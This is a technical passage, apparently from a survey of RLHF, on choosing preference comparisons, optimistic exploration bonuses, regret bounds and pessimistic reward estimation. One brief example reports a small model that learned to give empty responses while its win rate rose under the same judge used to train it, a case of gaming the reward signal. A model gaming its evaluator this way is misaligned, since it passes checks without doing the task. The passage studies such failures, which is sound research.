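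- Boltzmann exploration picks each response with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its estimated reward and τ a small constant. It favours responses that seem good, without considering how uncertain the estimates are.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across an ensemble, as Gleave and Irving had done.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one copy of the reward model at random and takes the response that copy scores highest. It then draws further copies until one of them has a different favourite, and compares the two.

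The last two methods need a reward model that represents its own uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues used an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input, the epistemic index, and gives a different plausible reward function for each value of the index. They built it as an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's last layer, and the index selected one of the ten. Training kept each network close to its own random starting point so that the networks' predictions would still differ where data were scarce.

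An ordinary reward model can predict single answers just as well, but it is worse at predicting several answers together. Suppose two people independently compare the legal replies. A single model that predicts 50% for each answer implies that the two people will agree half the time. An ensemble split evenly between 95% and 5% also averages 50% for each answer, but it implies that they will agree 90.5% of the time, because the learner's uncertainty is shared across both answers. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that their ordinary reward model and epistemic network were about equally good at individual predictions, but the epistemic network was much better at joint ones.

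The experiments compared methods by win rate. For each new prompt, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 responses, and a simulated evaluator compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth of the data to match the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000 comparisons. It also clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, the best method that didn't use uncertainty estimates. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

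Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept querying responses that could not be the best. Suppose there are four responses. Half the copies of the reward model score A at 4 and B at 3, and the other half reverse these scores. Similarly, half score C at 0 and D at −3, and the other half reverse them. The predicted probability of choosing A over B is then 73% or 27%, a variance of 0.05, while that of choosing C over D is 95% or 5%, a variance of 0.20. Infomax therefore queries C and D, even though every copy scores both below A and B. Double Thompson sampling queries A and B, because each has the highest score in half the copies.

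Infomax seeks information about the reward whether or not it helps identify the best response, a weakness that Information Directed Reward Learning was designed to correct in robots. This matters little early in training, when almost any information about the reward helps. Later, the open question is which of several good responses is best. The measure of success also favors double Thompson sampling, because the reward model only has to pick the best of 100 responses and isn't penalized for ranking the bad ones in the wrong order.

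### Choosing comparisons while the policy learns

In the 2024 experiment the language model itself never changed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the policy and the reward model together, starting from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions. Their main method, information-directed exploration, repeats these steps:

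1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the learner considers all 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, or heads, on top of the reward model's last layer predicts the choice probability for each pair.
3. The learner sends the pair whose predicted probability has the largest variance to the evaluator, who picks one response.
4. The 64 answers update the main reward model and then each of the 100 heads.
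5. The policy takes a small training step towards responses that the updated reward model prefers, and the cycle starts again with the new policy.

Each head is the sum of two networks, one that learns from the answers and one that keeps its random initial weights. Training can cancel the random part where there are enough data, but elsewhere it remains and makes the heads disagree. Together, the extra networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

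One example of the variance rule uses a prompt that asks whether a remark about water in vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral."

The selection rule is infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier but may be better suited to the new setting. The policy improves as it learns, so the sixteen responses are increasingly worth telling apart. The policy update also uses both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, so the reward model's accuracy on poor responses matters more.

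The policy update compares two responses at a time. If the reward model gives the first a probability p of beating the second, the update changes the first response's log-probability in proportion to p − ½ + ε. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, performance rose at first and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but made the final policy worse. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions.

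Uncertainty affects only which comparisons the evaluator sees. The policy trains on the main reward model's point estimate, with no optimistic bonus or pessimistic penalty for uncertainty.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration reached the win rate that fixed-data training reached with 200,000.

### How much comes from the choice of comparison

The tenfold saving has two sources, because the new method differs from fixed-data training both in when it updates and in what it asks. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

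| Algorithm | Which policy writes the responses | How it picks the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-data training | The original model throughout | At random |
| Periodic training | A policy retrained every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online training | A policy updated every 64 choices | At random |
| Information-directed exploration | A policy updated every 64 choices | Largest variance |

The win rate improves from the first row to the third, which shows the gain from updating online, and again from the third to the fourth, which shows the gain from choosing the comparison. (At 20,000 choices, periodic training is still identical to fixed-data training because it has not yet retrained.) *Efficient Exploration at Scale* plots all four curves but quantifies only the combined saving. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, likewise concludes that online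 and periodic training help but do not close the gap. Information-seeking comparisons therefore account for only part of the tenfold saving.

The last two rows also differ in the reward model, because information-directed exploration replaces a linear final layer with a small neural network. Asghari and colleagues report that this change did not help the other algorithms, so the choice of comparison probably explains most of the remaining difference.

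They also project that one million choices would be worth a billion under fixed-data training, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate after n choices to the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

with a and b estimated separately for each method. The experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the fixed-data curve has to hold for 5,000 times more data than anyone tested. Taken together with the tenfold saving at 20,000, the projection implies that each doubling of choices under the new method is worth about a 4.5-fold increase under the old one. The curve also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison, which under Bradley–Terry would require an unlimited lead in reward. The measured tenfold saving is much better supported.

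Both figures depend on a simulator. It scored each response with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then drew its answers exactly from the Bradley–Terry model. The same simulator calculated the win rates. Dwaracherla and colleagues had used a similar simulator, which gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, so the answers were very noisy. But the noise always had the form built into the learner, whereas real evaluators depart from that form in ways a later section describes.

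Using one judge for both training and testing can also hide failures. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model learned to give empty responses to all 16 sample prompts, while its win rate rose above 70% according to the same judge used to train it. Asghari and colleagues used a far stronger judge, and the responses they print are coherent, but only a test with people could show how much of the improvement people would notice.

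### When random choice does as well

Other recent studies have found that infomax and double Thompson sampling can do worse than random choice. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated responses to about 60,000 prompts with 30 open language models, used different rules to pick one pair per prompt, and had a large language model judge each pair. They then used each set of comparisons both to train a new reward model and to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

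The table gives the improvement over the starting model on standard benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as noise if they are below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model or below 0.02 for the reward model.

| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
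| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Infomax matched random selection for the reward model and did worse for fine-tuning. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection for both. It found good responses, so it often compared two strong answers, and DPO learns little from a pair with hardly any difference in quality.

The last two rows show new methods that look for pairs with a large difference. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the response that one copy of the reward model scores highest with the response that another copy scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. With either method, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones.

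These results do not contradict the theory of information gain, because a pair of responses can be a good training example even if asking about it provides little information. The comparison with a clear favourite in the previous section provided only 0.04 bits, but DPO can still use such a pair, since it trains the policy to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The training algorithm also matters, as random choice and double Thompson sampling both did remarkably well with two alternatives to DPO, though only on large datasets.

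The reward-model results also reverse the 2024 ranking, with infomax now ahead of double Thompson sampling. A likely reason is that the 2024 test only required the reward model to find the best of 100 responses from one language model, while a general benchmark also tests its judgement of weaker responses.

Oh and colleagues found even less benefit from active choice. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters by DPO, collecting new comparisons from the current policy during training. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. With a strong reward model as judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to be harmless reached a win rate of 61.5% with active choice and 60.9% with random choice. With GPT-5-mini as judge, random choice had a clearly higher win rate, 85.1% against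 66.4%. Active choice also took about 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds against 9.

Active choice did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random comparisons and the weaker judges, some runs collapsed and benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 10 to 12 points. With active choice, accuracy hardly changed. Each average covers only three runs. Neither part of the selection rule measures epistemic uncertainty, so the study is stronger evidence against this popular shortcut than against information gain. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses sampled from a capable policy are already varied enough for it to learn well from random pairs.

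*ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes another selection method for DPO, argues that the extra computing time of active selection usually costs far less than good human labels. Its experiments nevertheless relied on a reward model trained on human answers, because the policy kept generating new responses that nobody had compared, and collecting human labels each round would have been too expensive. A fixed pool of answered comparisons, like the one Melo and colleagues used, avoids that expense but cannot include the responses of a policy that is still learning.

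Two robotics studies from late 2026 did use human answers, with different results. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several ways of representing uncertainty in a reward model for simulated movement tasks. With answers from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods did better when queries were chosen actively than when they were chosen at random. None of them predicted the answers well either. Disagreement between annotators may be part of the reason, since the proposed method assumes a single evaluator.

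*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) had more success by using what people had already taught the robot. Its method identifies the features that the earlier teaching covered poorly, chooses comparisons that target them, and tells the person which features to attend to. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than either alone. The explanations help the evaluator notice the difference each comparison is meant to test, which information gain takes for granted.

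## Optimistic reward estimates and maximum information gain

Infomax can ask many questions about responses that could never be the best. An optimistic learner explores uncertain responses only when their reward might be high. It adds an uncertainty bonus to each response's estimated reward and picks the response with the highest total, which is the highest upper confidence bound. (Double Thompson sampling is a related method that acts on a randomly drawn plausible reward instead of the most favourable one.) The optimistic rule provably keeps regret low when the learner can calculate its uncertainty. The versions built for language models have weaker guarantees, and some can fail badly.

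### Why an optimistic choice limits regret

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument for optimism. If the optimistic estimate is right, the learner earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the evaluator's answer provides information that improves the learner's next estimate.

To turn this into a bound, suppose that in each round the learner picks one response and the evaluator compares it with a fixed baseline. Write r̂(y) for the estimated reward of response y and m(y) for the margin on either side, so that the true reward r(y) lies between r̂(y) − m(y) and r̂(y) + m(y). If the learner picks y_t and the best response is y*, then

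r(y*) ≤ r̂(y*) + m(y*) ≤ r̂(y_t) + m(y_t) ≤ r(y_t) + 2m(y_t).

The outer steps hold because the intervals contain the true rewards, and the middle step holds because y_t's interval has the highest upper end. The loss in that round is therefore at most 2m(y_t), the full width of that interval. The loss can be large only if the interval is wide, and each new comparison of y_t narrows it, so the same response can't keep causing large losses.

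In the earlier example, the optimistic learner makes the answers funnier because the interval for humour reaches 1.75, while the one for detail reaches only 1.12. Suppose humour is really worth −0.1. After 40 more comparisons, which double the data on humour, the estimate falls from 0.8 to about 0.35 and the margin to 0.67. The upper end is now 1.02, below the 1.12 for detail, so the learner switches to making the answers more detailed. If detail is really worth 0.8, the learner's regret over those 40 comparisons is 40 × 0.9 = 36.

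A learner that only seeks information would keep asking about humour until it was as certain about humour as about detail. That would take 320 more comparisons, over which it would lose 288. It would then alternate between the two and lose 0.9 every other round for as long as it ran, because its rule ignores which change people like. Its estimates would end up more accurate than the optimistic learner's.

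### Maximum information gain

Total regret is at most the sum of these widths, so bounding it requires a limit on how long the intervals can stay wide. That limit depends on the set of candidate reward functions. If the responses' rewards are unrelated to each other, the learner has to try every response, but if two weights determine every reward, a few hundred comparisons remove most of the uncertainty about the rewards.

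Maximum information gain, γ_T, measures how much there is to learn. It is the most that any T observations could reveal about the reward function. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, define it as

γ_T = max ½ log det( I + K / (λκ) )

where the maximum is over every possible choice of T questions. K is the kernel matrix, a table with a row and a column for each question. Its entries measure how closely related two questions are, in the sense that an answer to one helps to predict an answer to the other. The number λ sets how strongly the fit favours simple reward functions, and κ is a constant that depends on how flat the logistic curve becomes. The formula is exact for Gaussian rewards observed with Gaussian noise. For comparisons, it is a convenient stand-in.

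The determinant accounts for overlap between questions. With λκ = 1 and 400 comparisons, the formula gives 200 bits, or half a bit per question, if no two questions are related, since K is then the identity matrix. It gives only 4.3 bits if the learner asks the same question 400 times, because each repetition adds less information than the one before.

A linear reward lies between these extremes. The relation between two questions is then the inner product of their feature differences, and the determinant becomes the one that Shen and colleagues maximised to choose a batch, apart from their weights and the added identity matrix. The 40 comparisons about humour and 360 about detail yield 6.9 bits. An even split yields 7.7 bits, the most possible for two features if every difference has length one, so γ_400 is 7.7 bits. In general, with d features,

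γ_T = (d/2) log( 1 + T / (dλκ) )

to within rounding. Once T is large, each doubling of the number of comparisons adds only about half a bit per feature. This slow, logarithmic growth makes good regret bounds possible.

γ_T enters the regret bound twice. It first widens the confidence intervals. Pásztor and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted probability that one response beats another differs from the true probability by at most b_T · s_T. The factor s_T is the learner's uncertainty about that particular pair, and it shrinks as related comparisons accumulate. The factor b_T is the same for every pair. For the logistic curve it comes to

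b_T = B + ½ √( (2κ/λ) · (γ_T + log(1/δ)) )

where B limits how complicated the true reward can be. The interval has to hold for every pair and every round at once, although the learner picks its questions after seeing earlier answers. A richer class of reward functions can fit more patterns in the noise, so its intervals need a larger safety factor.

γ_T then limits the sum of the widths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of s over T rounds is at most √T times the square root of the sum of s². Each s² is, up to a constant, the information that the round's comparison provided, and all the comparisons together cannot provide more than γ_T. For an optimistic learner that compares each response with a fixed baseline, Pásztor and colleagues obtain

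regret ≤ C · b_T · √(T γ_T)

where C is a constant. Since b_T grows like √γ_T, the whole bound grows like γ_T √T. They prove a bound of the same order for MaxMinLCB, a method that chooses both responses in the pair, which a later section describes.

For a linear reward the bound grows like d√T, ignoring logarithms, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, note that no method can improve on this dependence on d and T for linear rewards in general. But the bound may not be useful until T is very large. With the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, d√T is smaller than T only after about 17 million comparisons. Real rewards may depend mainly on far fewer directions, and learning would then be faster than the bound suggests.

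γ_T grows faster for more flexible reward functions. For a very smooth nonlinear class (the radial basis function kernel), it grows at most like (log T)^(d+1). For the rougher Matérn class with smoothness ν, it grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)). Pásztor and colleagues describe the resulting regret bound as sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, but for the Matérn class γ_T √T does so only if ν is greater than d/2. One of their experiments describes restaurants with 32 features, so ν would have to exceed 16, which is a far smoother function than people usually assume.

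The learner also does worse if it assumes too simple a reward. Pásztor and colleagues ran several optimistic learners on the Ackley function, a standard test with many local peaks. The regret of the one that assumed a linear reward grew in proportion to T. Assuming a linear reward gives a small γ_T and narrow intervals, but this doesn't help if the intervals exclude the true reward.

### Weighing regret against information

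Optimism takes information into account only indirectly, through the width of the interval. Information-directed sampling weighs the two explicitly. In each round it minimises the information ratio,

Ψ = (expected regret)² / (information gain).

A question with a ratio of 0.15 can have a regret of 0.3 if it yields 0.6 units of information, but only 0.1 if it yields 0.067 units. A low ratio in every round keeps total regret low, because the regret in each round is at most the square root of the product of Ψ and the information gained, and the total information is limited. If Ψ never exceeds a constant c, the same Cauchy–Schwarz step gives a total regret of about √(c T γ_T).

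Kirschner and Krause developed their version for measurements with an unknown, drifting offset, such as readings from a laser's gas detector, because comparing two settings cancels the offset. The learner keeps a current favourite and calculates δ, the most it could plausibly be losing by using that favourite. For each alternative, it estimates the possible loss Δ and the information I from comparing the alternative with the favourite. It then picks the alternative and a probability p of making the comparison that minimise

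((1 − p)δ + pΔ)² / (p I).

For example, if δ = 0.1, Δ = 0.5 and I = 0.4, the best p is 0.25, so the learner compares the alternative in a quarter of the rounds and shows the favourite in the rest. This gives a ratio of 0.4, while making the comparison every round would give 0.63. As δ falls, the learner makes the comparison less often.

The proof of its regret bound relies on optimism. Kirschner and Krause show that the most optimistic alternative always has a small enough ratio, and the learner's choice can only have a smaller one. The bound therefore has the same order, γ_T √T for comparisons. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the method assumes the same noise level for every pair. Despite the similar name, the information-directed exploration that Asghari and colleagues used on language models has no regret term.

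Pásztor and colleagues tested these approaches over 2,000 comparisons, giving every learner the same confidence intervals. The optimistic learner in the table, MultiSBM, takes one response from its recent choices and pairs it with the response with the highest upper bound. The information-seeking learner, MaxInP, picks the most uncertain pair among responses that could still be the best, so it takes some account of value. The last row uses Yelp restaurant ratings, with missing ratings filled in, and the other rows use standard test functions.

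| Task | Optimistic | Information-directed | Information-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 25 | 58 | 109 |
| Ackley | 65 | 111 | 120 |
| Eggholder | 134 | 141 | 230 |
| Yelp restaurants | 199 | 255 | 409 |

These are regrets, so lower is better. The information-seeking learner had the highest regret of the three in all eight tasks that Pásztor and colleagues tried, including the four not shown here. Optimism usually had the lowest regret, although information-directed sampling did very slightly better in one task. The simulated evaluators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

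### Optimism in language models

Reliable confidence intervals for a large neural network are extremely hard to calculate. In 2024, three groups independently found a way to be optimistic without them. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, call their method VPO, Xie and colleagues call theirs XPO, and Zhang and colleagues call theirs SELM, for Self-Exploring Language Models. All three change how the learner fits the reward. Instead of the reward that best explains the answers, the learner picks the one that maximises

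log-likelihood(r) + α · J*(r), where J*(r) = max_π { E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

J*(r) is the score that the best policy would achieve if r were the true reward, after the usual KL penalty, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Raising the reward of a response that the evaluator has compared a hundred times makes the fit worse, but the reward of a response nobody has compared can rise without worsening the fit, and the next policy will then generate that response more often. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, explain that this amounts to choosing the most favourable reward in a confidence set, which contains all the rewards that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus in the same objective to make a learner pessimistic about fixed data.

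The learner could increase the bonus indefinitely without learning anything, because raising every reward equally increases J* without affecting the fit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by choosing a fixed calibration policy, π_cal, and requiring its average reward to be zero. J* then measures how much higher the best policy's average reward could be than π_cal's.

This also makes the bonus easy to calculate. Under the KL penalty, the reward of a response equals β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Averaging over the calibration policy's responses gives

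J*(r) = −β · E_cal[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ].

The learner can therefore skip the reward model and train the policy directly, as in DPO, with an extra term that lowers the probability of responses the calibration policy tends to generate. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses become more likely. XPO, which adds a single line to DPO, draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and its extra term lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses.

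Xie and colleagues prove that some such push is necessary. They consider online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy and explores only by chance. Even with only two possible responses, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy the learner produces in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. This happens because the reference policy gives the better response so little probability that the learner never samples it. The period lasts about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. According to Li and Yan, the best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02.

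The guarantees for the new methods have very different constants. For linear rewards, Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's regret grows like √T, as it does for ordinary optimistic learners, but with a factor of exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the weights. If C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000. Xie and colleagues avoid the explicit exponential in 1/β. Their bound depends on a coverability coefficient, which is small when a single distribution, chosen with hindsight, can cover everything the possible policies might produce. The coefficient can be small even if the reference policy almost never produces the best response. The bound still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

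Small experiments support the basic idea. Cen and colleagues simulated a choice among ten responses with random rewards. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly more regret than a learner with no bonus in the first 100 rounds but less in the long run, as is usual when a learner explores early. In a preliminary language model test, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less data.

### Comparing two poor responses

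The argument for optimism assumed that the evaluator compares each chosen response with a fixed baseline. VPO instead draws both responses from the current policy. Li and Yan show that this can fail badly even with only three responses. The good response, G, has a reward of 1, and the poor responses, P and Q, have rewards of 0. The reference policy and the first policy both give each response a probability of 1/3. The calibration policy gives G a probability above 1/2. Let the highest reward the learner considers possible be r_max = 1, and let β = 0.1.

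1. The first policy draws two responses. With probability 4/9, neither is G.
2. The evaluator compares P and Q, or two copies of one of them. The answer says nothing about G.
3. The learner fits the reward. The bonus favours rewards under which some policy is far ahead of the calibration policy, and that policy mostly writes G. The fit therefore gives G the lowest possible reward, 0, and gives P or Q the highest, 1. Nothing in the data contradicts it.
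4. The new policy writes G with a probability of less than 1 in 22,000. The next comparison is almost certainly between P and Q again, and the cycle repeats.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for up to exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, whatever the size of the bonus. The result requires r_max/β to be at least 3. In this example r_max/β is 10, so the learner can be stuck for about 11,000 rounds, with a loss of more than 0.9 in each round. If r_max/β were 20, it could be stuck for about 240 million rounds.

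Choosing P and Q is neither good nor informative, although an optimistic choice is supposed to be one or the other. The learner's estimates of how P and Q compare with G are optimistic, but it only has them compared with each other. If the evaluator scored each response, trying P once or twice would reveal that it is poor. A comparison reveals only the difference between the two responses shown, so the learner has to show the pair whose difference is uncertain.

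The proof for this example requires a calibration policy that gives G more than half its probability, so it does not cover one that gives all three responses equal probability. Cen and colleagues calibrated with the reference policy in their simulations, so the failure need not appear there.

Drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy, as XPO and SELM do with the reference policy, does not solve the problem in a second example from Li and Yan. In this example, one response has the highest reward, r_max, another has a reward of r_max − 2, and a third has a reward of 0. The reference policy nearly always produces the third and gives each of the others a probability of only 1/N.

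If r_max = 10, the best response beats the worst 99.995% of the time, and the middle one beats it 99.97% of the time. Both win almost every comparison with the worst, so the learner can't tell them apart, even though the evaluator would prefer the best to the middle one 88% of the time if shown both. Li and Yan's result implies that the learner may be stuck for 10,000 rounds if N = 10,000. It guarantees only a loss of at least 0.01 with probability 1/64, which is much weaker than in the first example, but the actual loss can be far larger. At β = 0.1, a policy that splits its probability equally between the two better responses loses about 0.93.

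### Comparing successive policies

A fixed point of comparison thus fails if the learner never shows it or if it is so poor that everything beats it. Li and Yan therefore update the point of comparison as the policy changes. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy. It uses the current policy for calibration when it fits the next reward, so the bonus favours rewards under which another policy could beat the current one.

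In the first example, a learner that had only shown P and Q would now look for rewards under which something beats them. It has never tried G, so G is the natural candidate and would probably be in the next comparison. In the second example, the responses in each comparison improve along with the policy, so the learner soon compares the best response with the middle one.

Li and Yan prove that the regret grows like

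N^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))

times a polynomial in the number of responses, the range of the rewards and log T. Here N measures how strongly the reference policy may favour a response that evaluators like much less. No factor is exponential in r_max/β. With β = 0.1 and N = 10,000, N^β is only 2.5, whereas the second example shows that a fixed reference policy can cost regret proportional to N. The price is a slightly faster growth with T. The exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1, compared with 0.5 for the older bounds.

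The proof covers bandits without prompts, in which the learner chooses repeatedly from one fixed list of responses and learns about each separately. The bound contains the square of the number of responses. With 1,000 responses, it is too loose to be informative until about a trillion rounds, and a language model can write far more than 1,000 responses. A useful guarantee for language models would need to cover a learner that generalises from one response to similar ones, as the linear reward allows.

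*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does allow for prompts and for similarities between responses. Its optimistic algorithm also compares the current policy with the previous one, but it calculates an explicit uncertainty bonus for each response. For a linear reward with a fixed number of features, the algorithm's regret grows only as log T, up to further logarithmic factors.

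The improvement comes from the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. The penalty makes the policy change gradually as the reward changes, and near the optimum a small change in the policy causes very little loss. Without the penalty, a tiny error in the reward can switch the policy from one response to another, and the loss can be as large as the error. Wu and colleagues show that, with the penalty, an error of ε in the reward causes a loss of at most about ε²/β. Regret then depends on the sum of the squared widths, which the information limit bounds directly, without the extra factor of √T. This helps only when the errors are smaller than β. At β = 0.01, the formula allows an error of 0.1 to cause a loss of up to 1, which is worse than the ordinary bound.

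Li and Yan conjectured that the exponential factors could not be removed without slower progress with T. This seems not to hold when the rewards lie between 0 and 1, because Wu and colleagues prove a bound that grows only in proportion to 1/β. The exponential factor in 1/β may therefore come from the simplified bonus in VPO rather than from learning by comparison. However, Wu and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a known finite class, and calculating their bonus requires solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round.

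The theory covers a family of penalties called f-divergences. Each one averages a convex function f of the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the reference policy's responses. The usual KL penalty has f(u) = u log u. Adding (u − 1)² to this function penalizes large departures from the reference policy more heavily and gives a smaller constant in the regret bound. Forward KL, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction, has f(u) = −log u and a larger constant.

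Wu and colleagues also propose a method that needs no uncertainty bonus. It favours responses whose probability would change most if the reward estimate changed, because errors in their estimated rewards harm the policy most. With the KL penalty, this mostly means sampling from the current policy. In simulations with ten responses and 25 features, the method did better than their optimistic algorithm. Greedy sampling, which follows the estimated reward, was also competitive, for reasons discussed in a later section.

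### Bonuses that favour familiar responses

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, object to J*(r) as a bonus for a different reason. They argue that an optimistic bonus should most strongly encourage responses the learner has rarely sampled, and they prove that J*(r) does not.

Li and colleagues show that with the KL penalty, adding J*(r) has no effect on the policy. The learner can collect the whole bonus by raising every reward equally, which is the loophole described earlier. VPO's calibration rule closes it, so the proof applies to the general formula but not to VPO as Cen and colleagues run it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the practical versions of VPO, XPO and SELM have been effective, and show that all three fit within their own framework.

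The problem is worse for other penalties. With forward KL, the bonus is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the reference policy's responses. This average is highest when the two policies are identical, so the bonus pulls the learner towards responses the reference policy already favours. Li and colleagues tested the bonus by training two language models with each of two non-KL penalties. It lowered the win rate by 1 to 4 percentage points in three of the four cases and raised it by about half a point in the other.

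Li and colleagues' alternative, the General Exploratory Bonus, uses a function that decreases as the policy's probability of a response rises. The simplest version for the KL penalty is −π(y|x), averaged over responses from the reference policy, so the bonus grows as probability moves away from responses the reference policy is likely to produce. In practice, they apply it only to responses that lost their comparison, since it would otherwise also make good responses less likely.

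The method uses rarity as a substitute for uncertainty, but the two can differ. The reference policy almost never writes a string of random characters, yet a reward model may already be certain that people dislike it. The reward model may also be uncertain about a common kind of answer, if that answer raises a question evaluators have never settled. An ensemble could distinguish these cases but would need more computation.

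The main experiment trained each language model for three rounds on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with a reward model in place of human evaluators. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against its starting version. All of these results are with the KL penalty. Li and colleagues tried three versions of their bonus, so the last row gives a range.

| Bonus | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
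|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| General Exploratory Bonus | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

None of the three older methods clearly beats plain DPO on both models. The new bonus does, but only by one to three points. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, plain DPO won 25.7% of comparisons for the Llama model, and the new versions won between 24.9% and 28.3%. The new bonus led the policy to write more responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, but the variety of words and phrases hardly changed, so the policy explored only slightly more than before.

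Performance was stable when the bonus was between a hundredth and a millionth the size of the main training loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning, and smaller ones had no effect.

The benefit was larger when good responses were hard to find. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the roughly 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest, using a program to check the answers, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a new problem was correct. Plain DPO solved 57.8% of the problems in OlympiadBench and 23.2% of those in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The new bonus raised these figures to 64.6–65.8% on OlympiadBench and 28.2–29.5% on the AIME.

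Xie and colleagues proved that waiting for a good response by chance can take exponentially long in this situation. Optimism is also unusually safe here, because a program that checks answers makes far fewer mistakes than a person choosing between two replies, and a wrong attempt at a competition problem harms nobody.

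## Pessimistic value estimation from fixed data

An optimistic learner can overrate a response without lasting harm, because the evaluator's answers soon correct the estimate. With fixed data, no new answers arrive to correct it, so the policy may keep producing the overrated response for as long as people use it. A pessimistic learner guards against this by assigning each policy the lowest value consistent with the data.

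### How maximisation finds overestimates

Suppose ten responses have a true reward of 0.5 and plenty of data, so the standard error of each estimate is 0.1. Ten others have a true reward of 0 and little data, with a standard error of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Even so, the highest estimate among the ten poorly measured responses averages about 1.5. A learner that picks the response with the highest estimate will pick one of these lower-reward responses about 95% of the time. If it first subtracts two standard errors from every estimate, it will do so only about 7% of the time.

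Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, break the loss down in a way that shows where the trouble lies. If r* is the true reward, r̂ the learned one and π̂ the policy that maximises r̂, then for any other policy π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

The term with π is the amount by which the reward model underestimates the value of π. This is an ordinary estimation error, because π does not depend on the data. The term with π̂ is the amount by which the reward model overestimates the value of the policy it produced. It is much harder to bound, because the same data determine both the model's errors and π̂, and optimization favors policies whose value the model overestimates.

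Collecting enough data to cover everything the policy might write is impractical, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Xiong and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to this limited coverage. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses is accurate for similar responses, but becomes less accurate as training moves the policy away from them.

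If pessimism keeps the learned reward from overrating the chosen policy, E_π̂[r̂ − r*] is at most zero, and only the error from underrating π remains.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to comparisons in four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by logistic regression, as usual.
2. Build the confidence set, the ellipse of plausible weights around θ̂.
3. For each policy, find the lowest expected value that any weights in the set give it.
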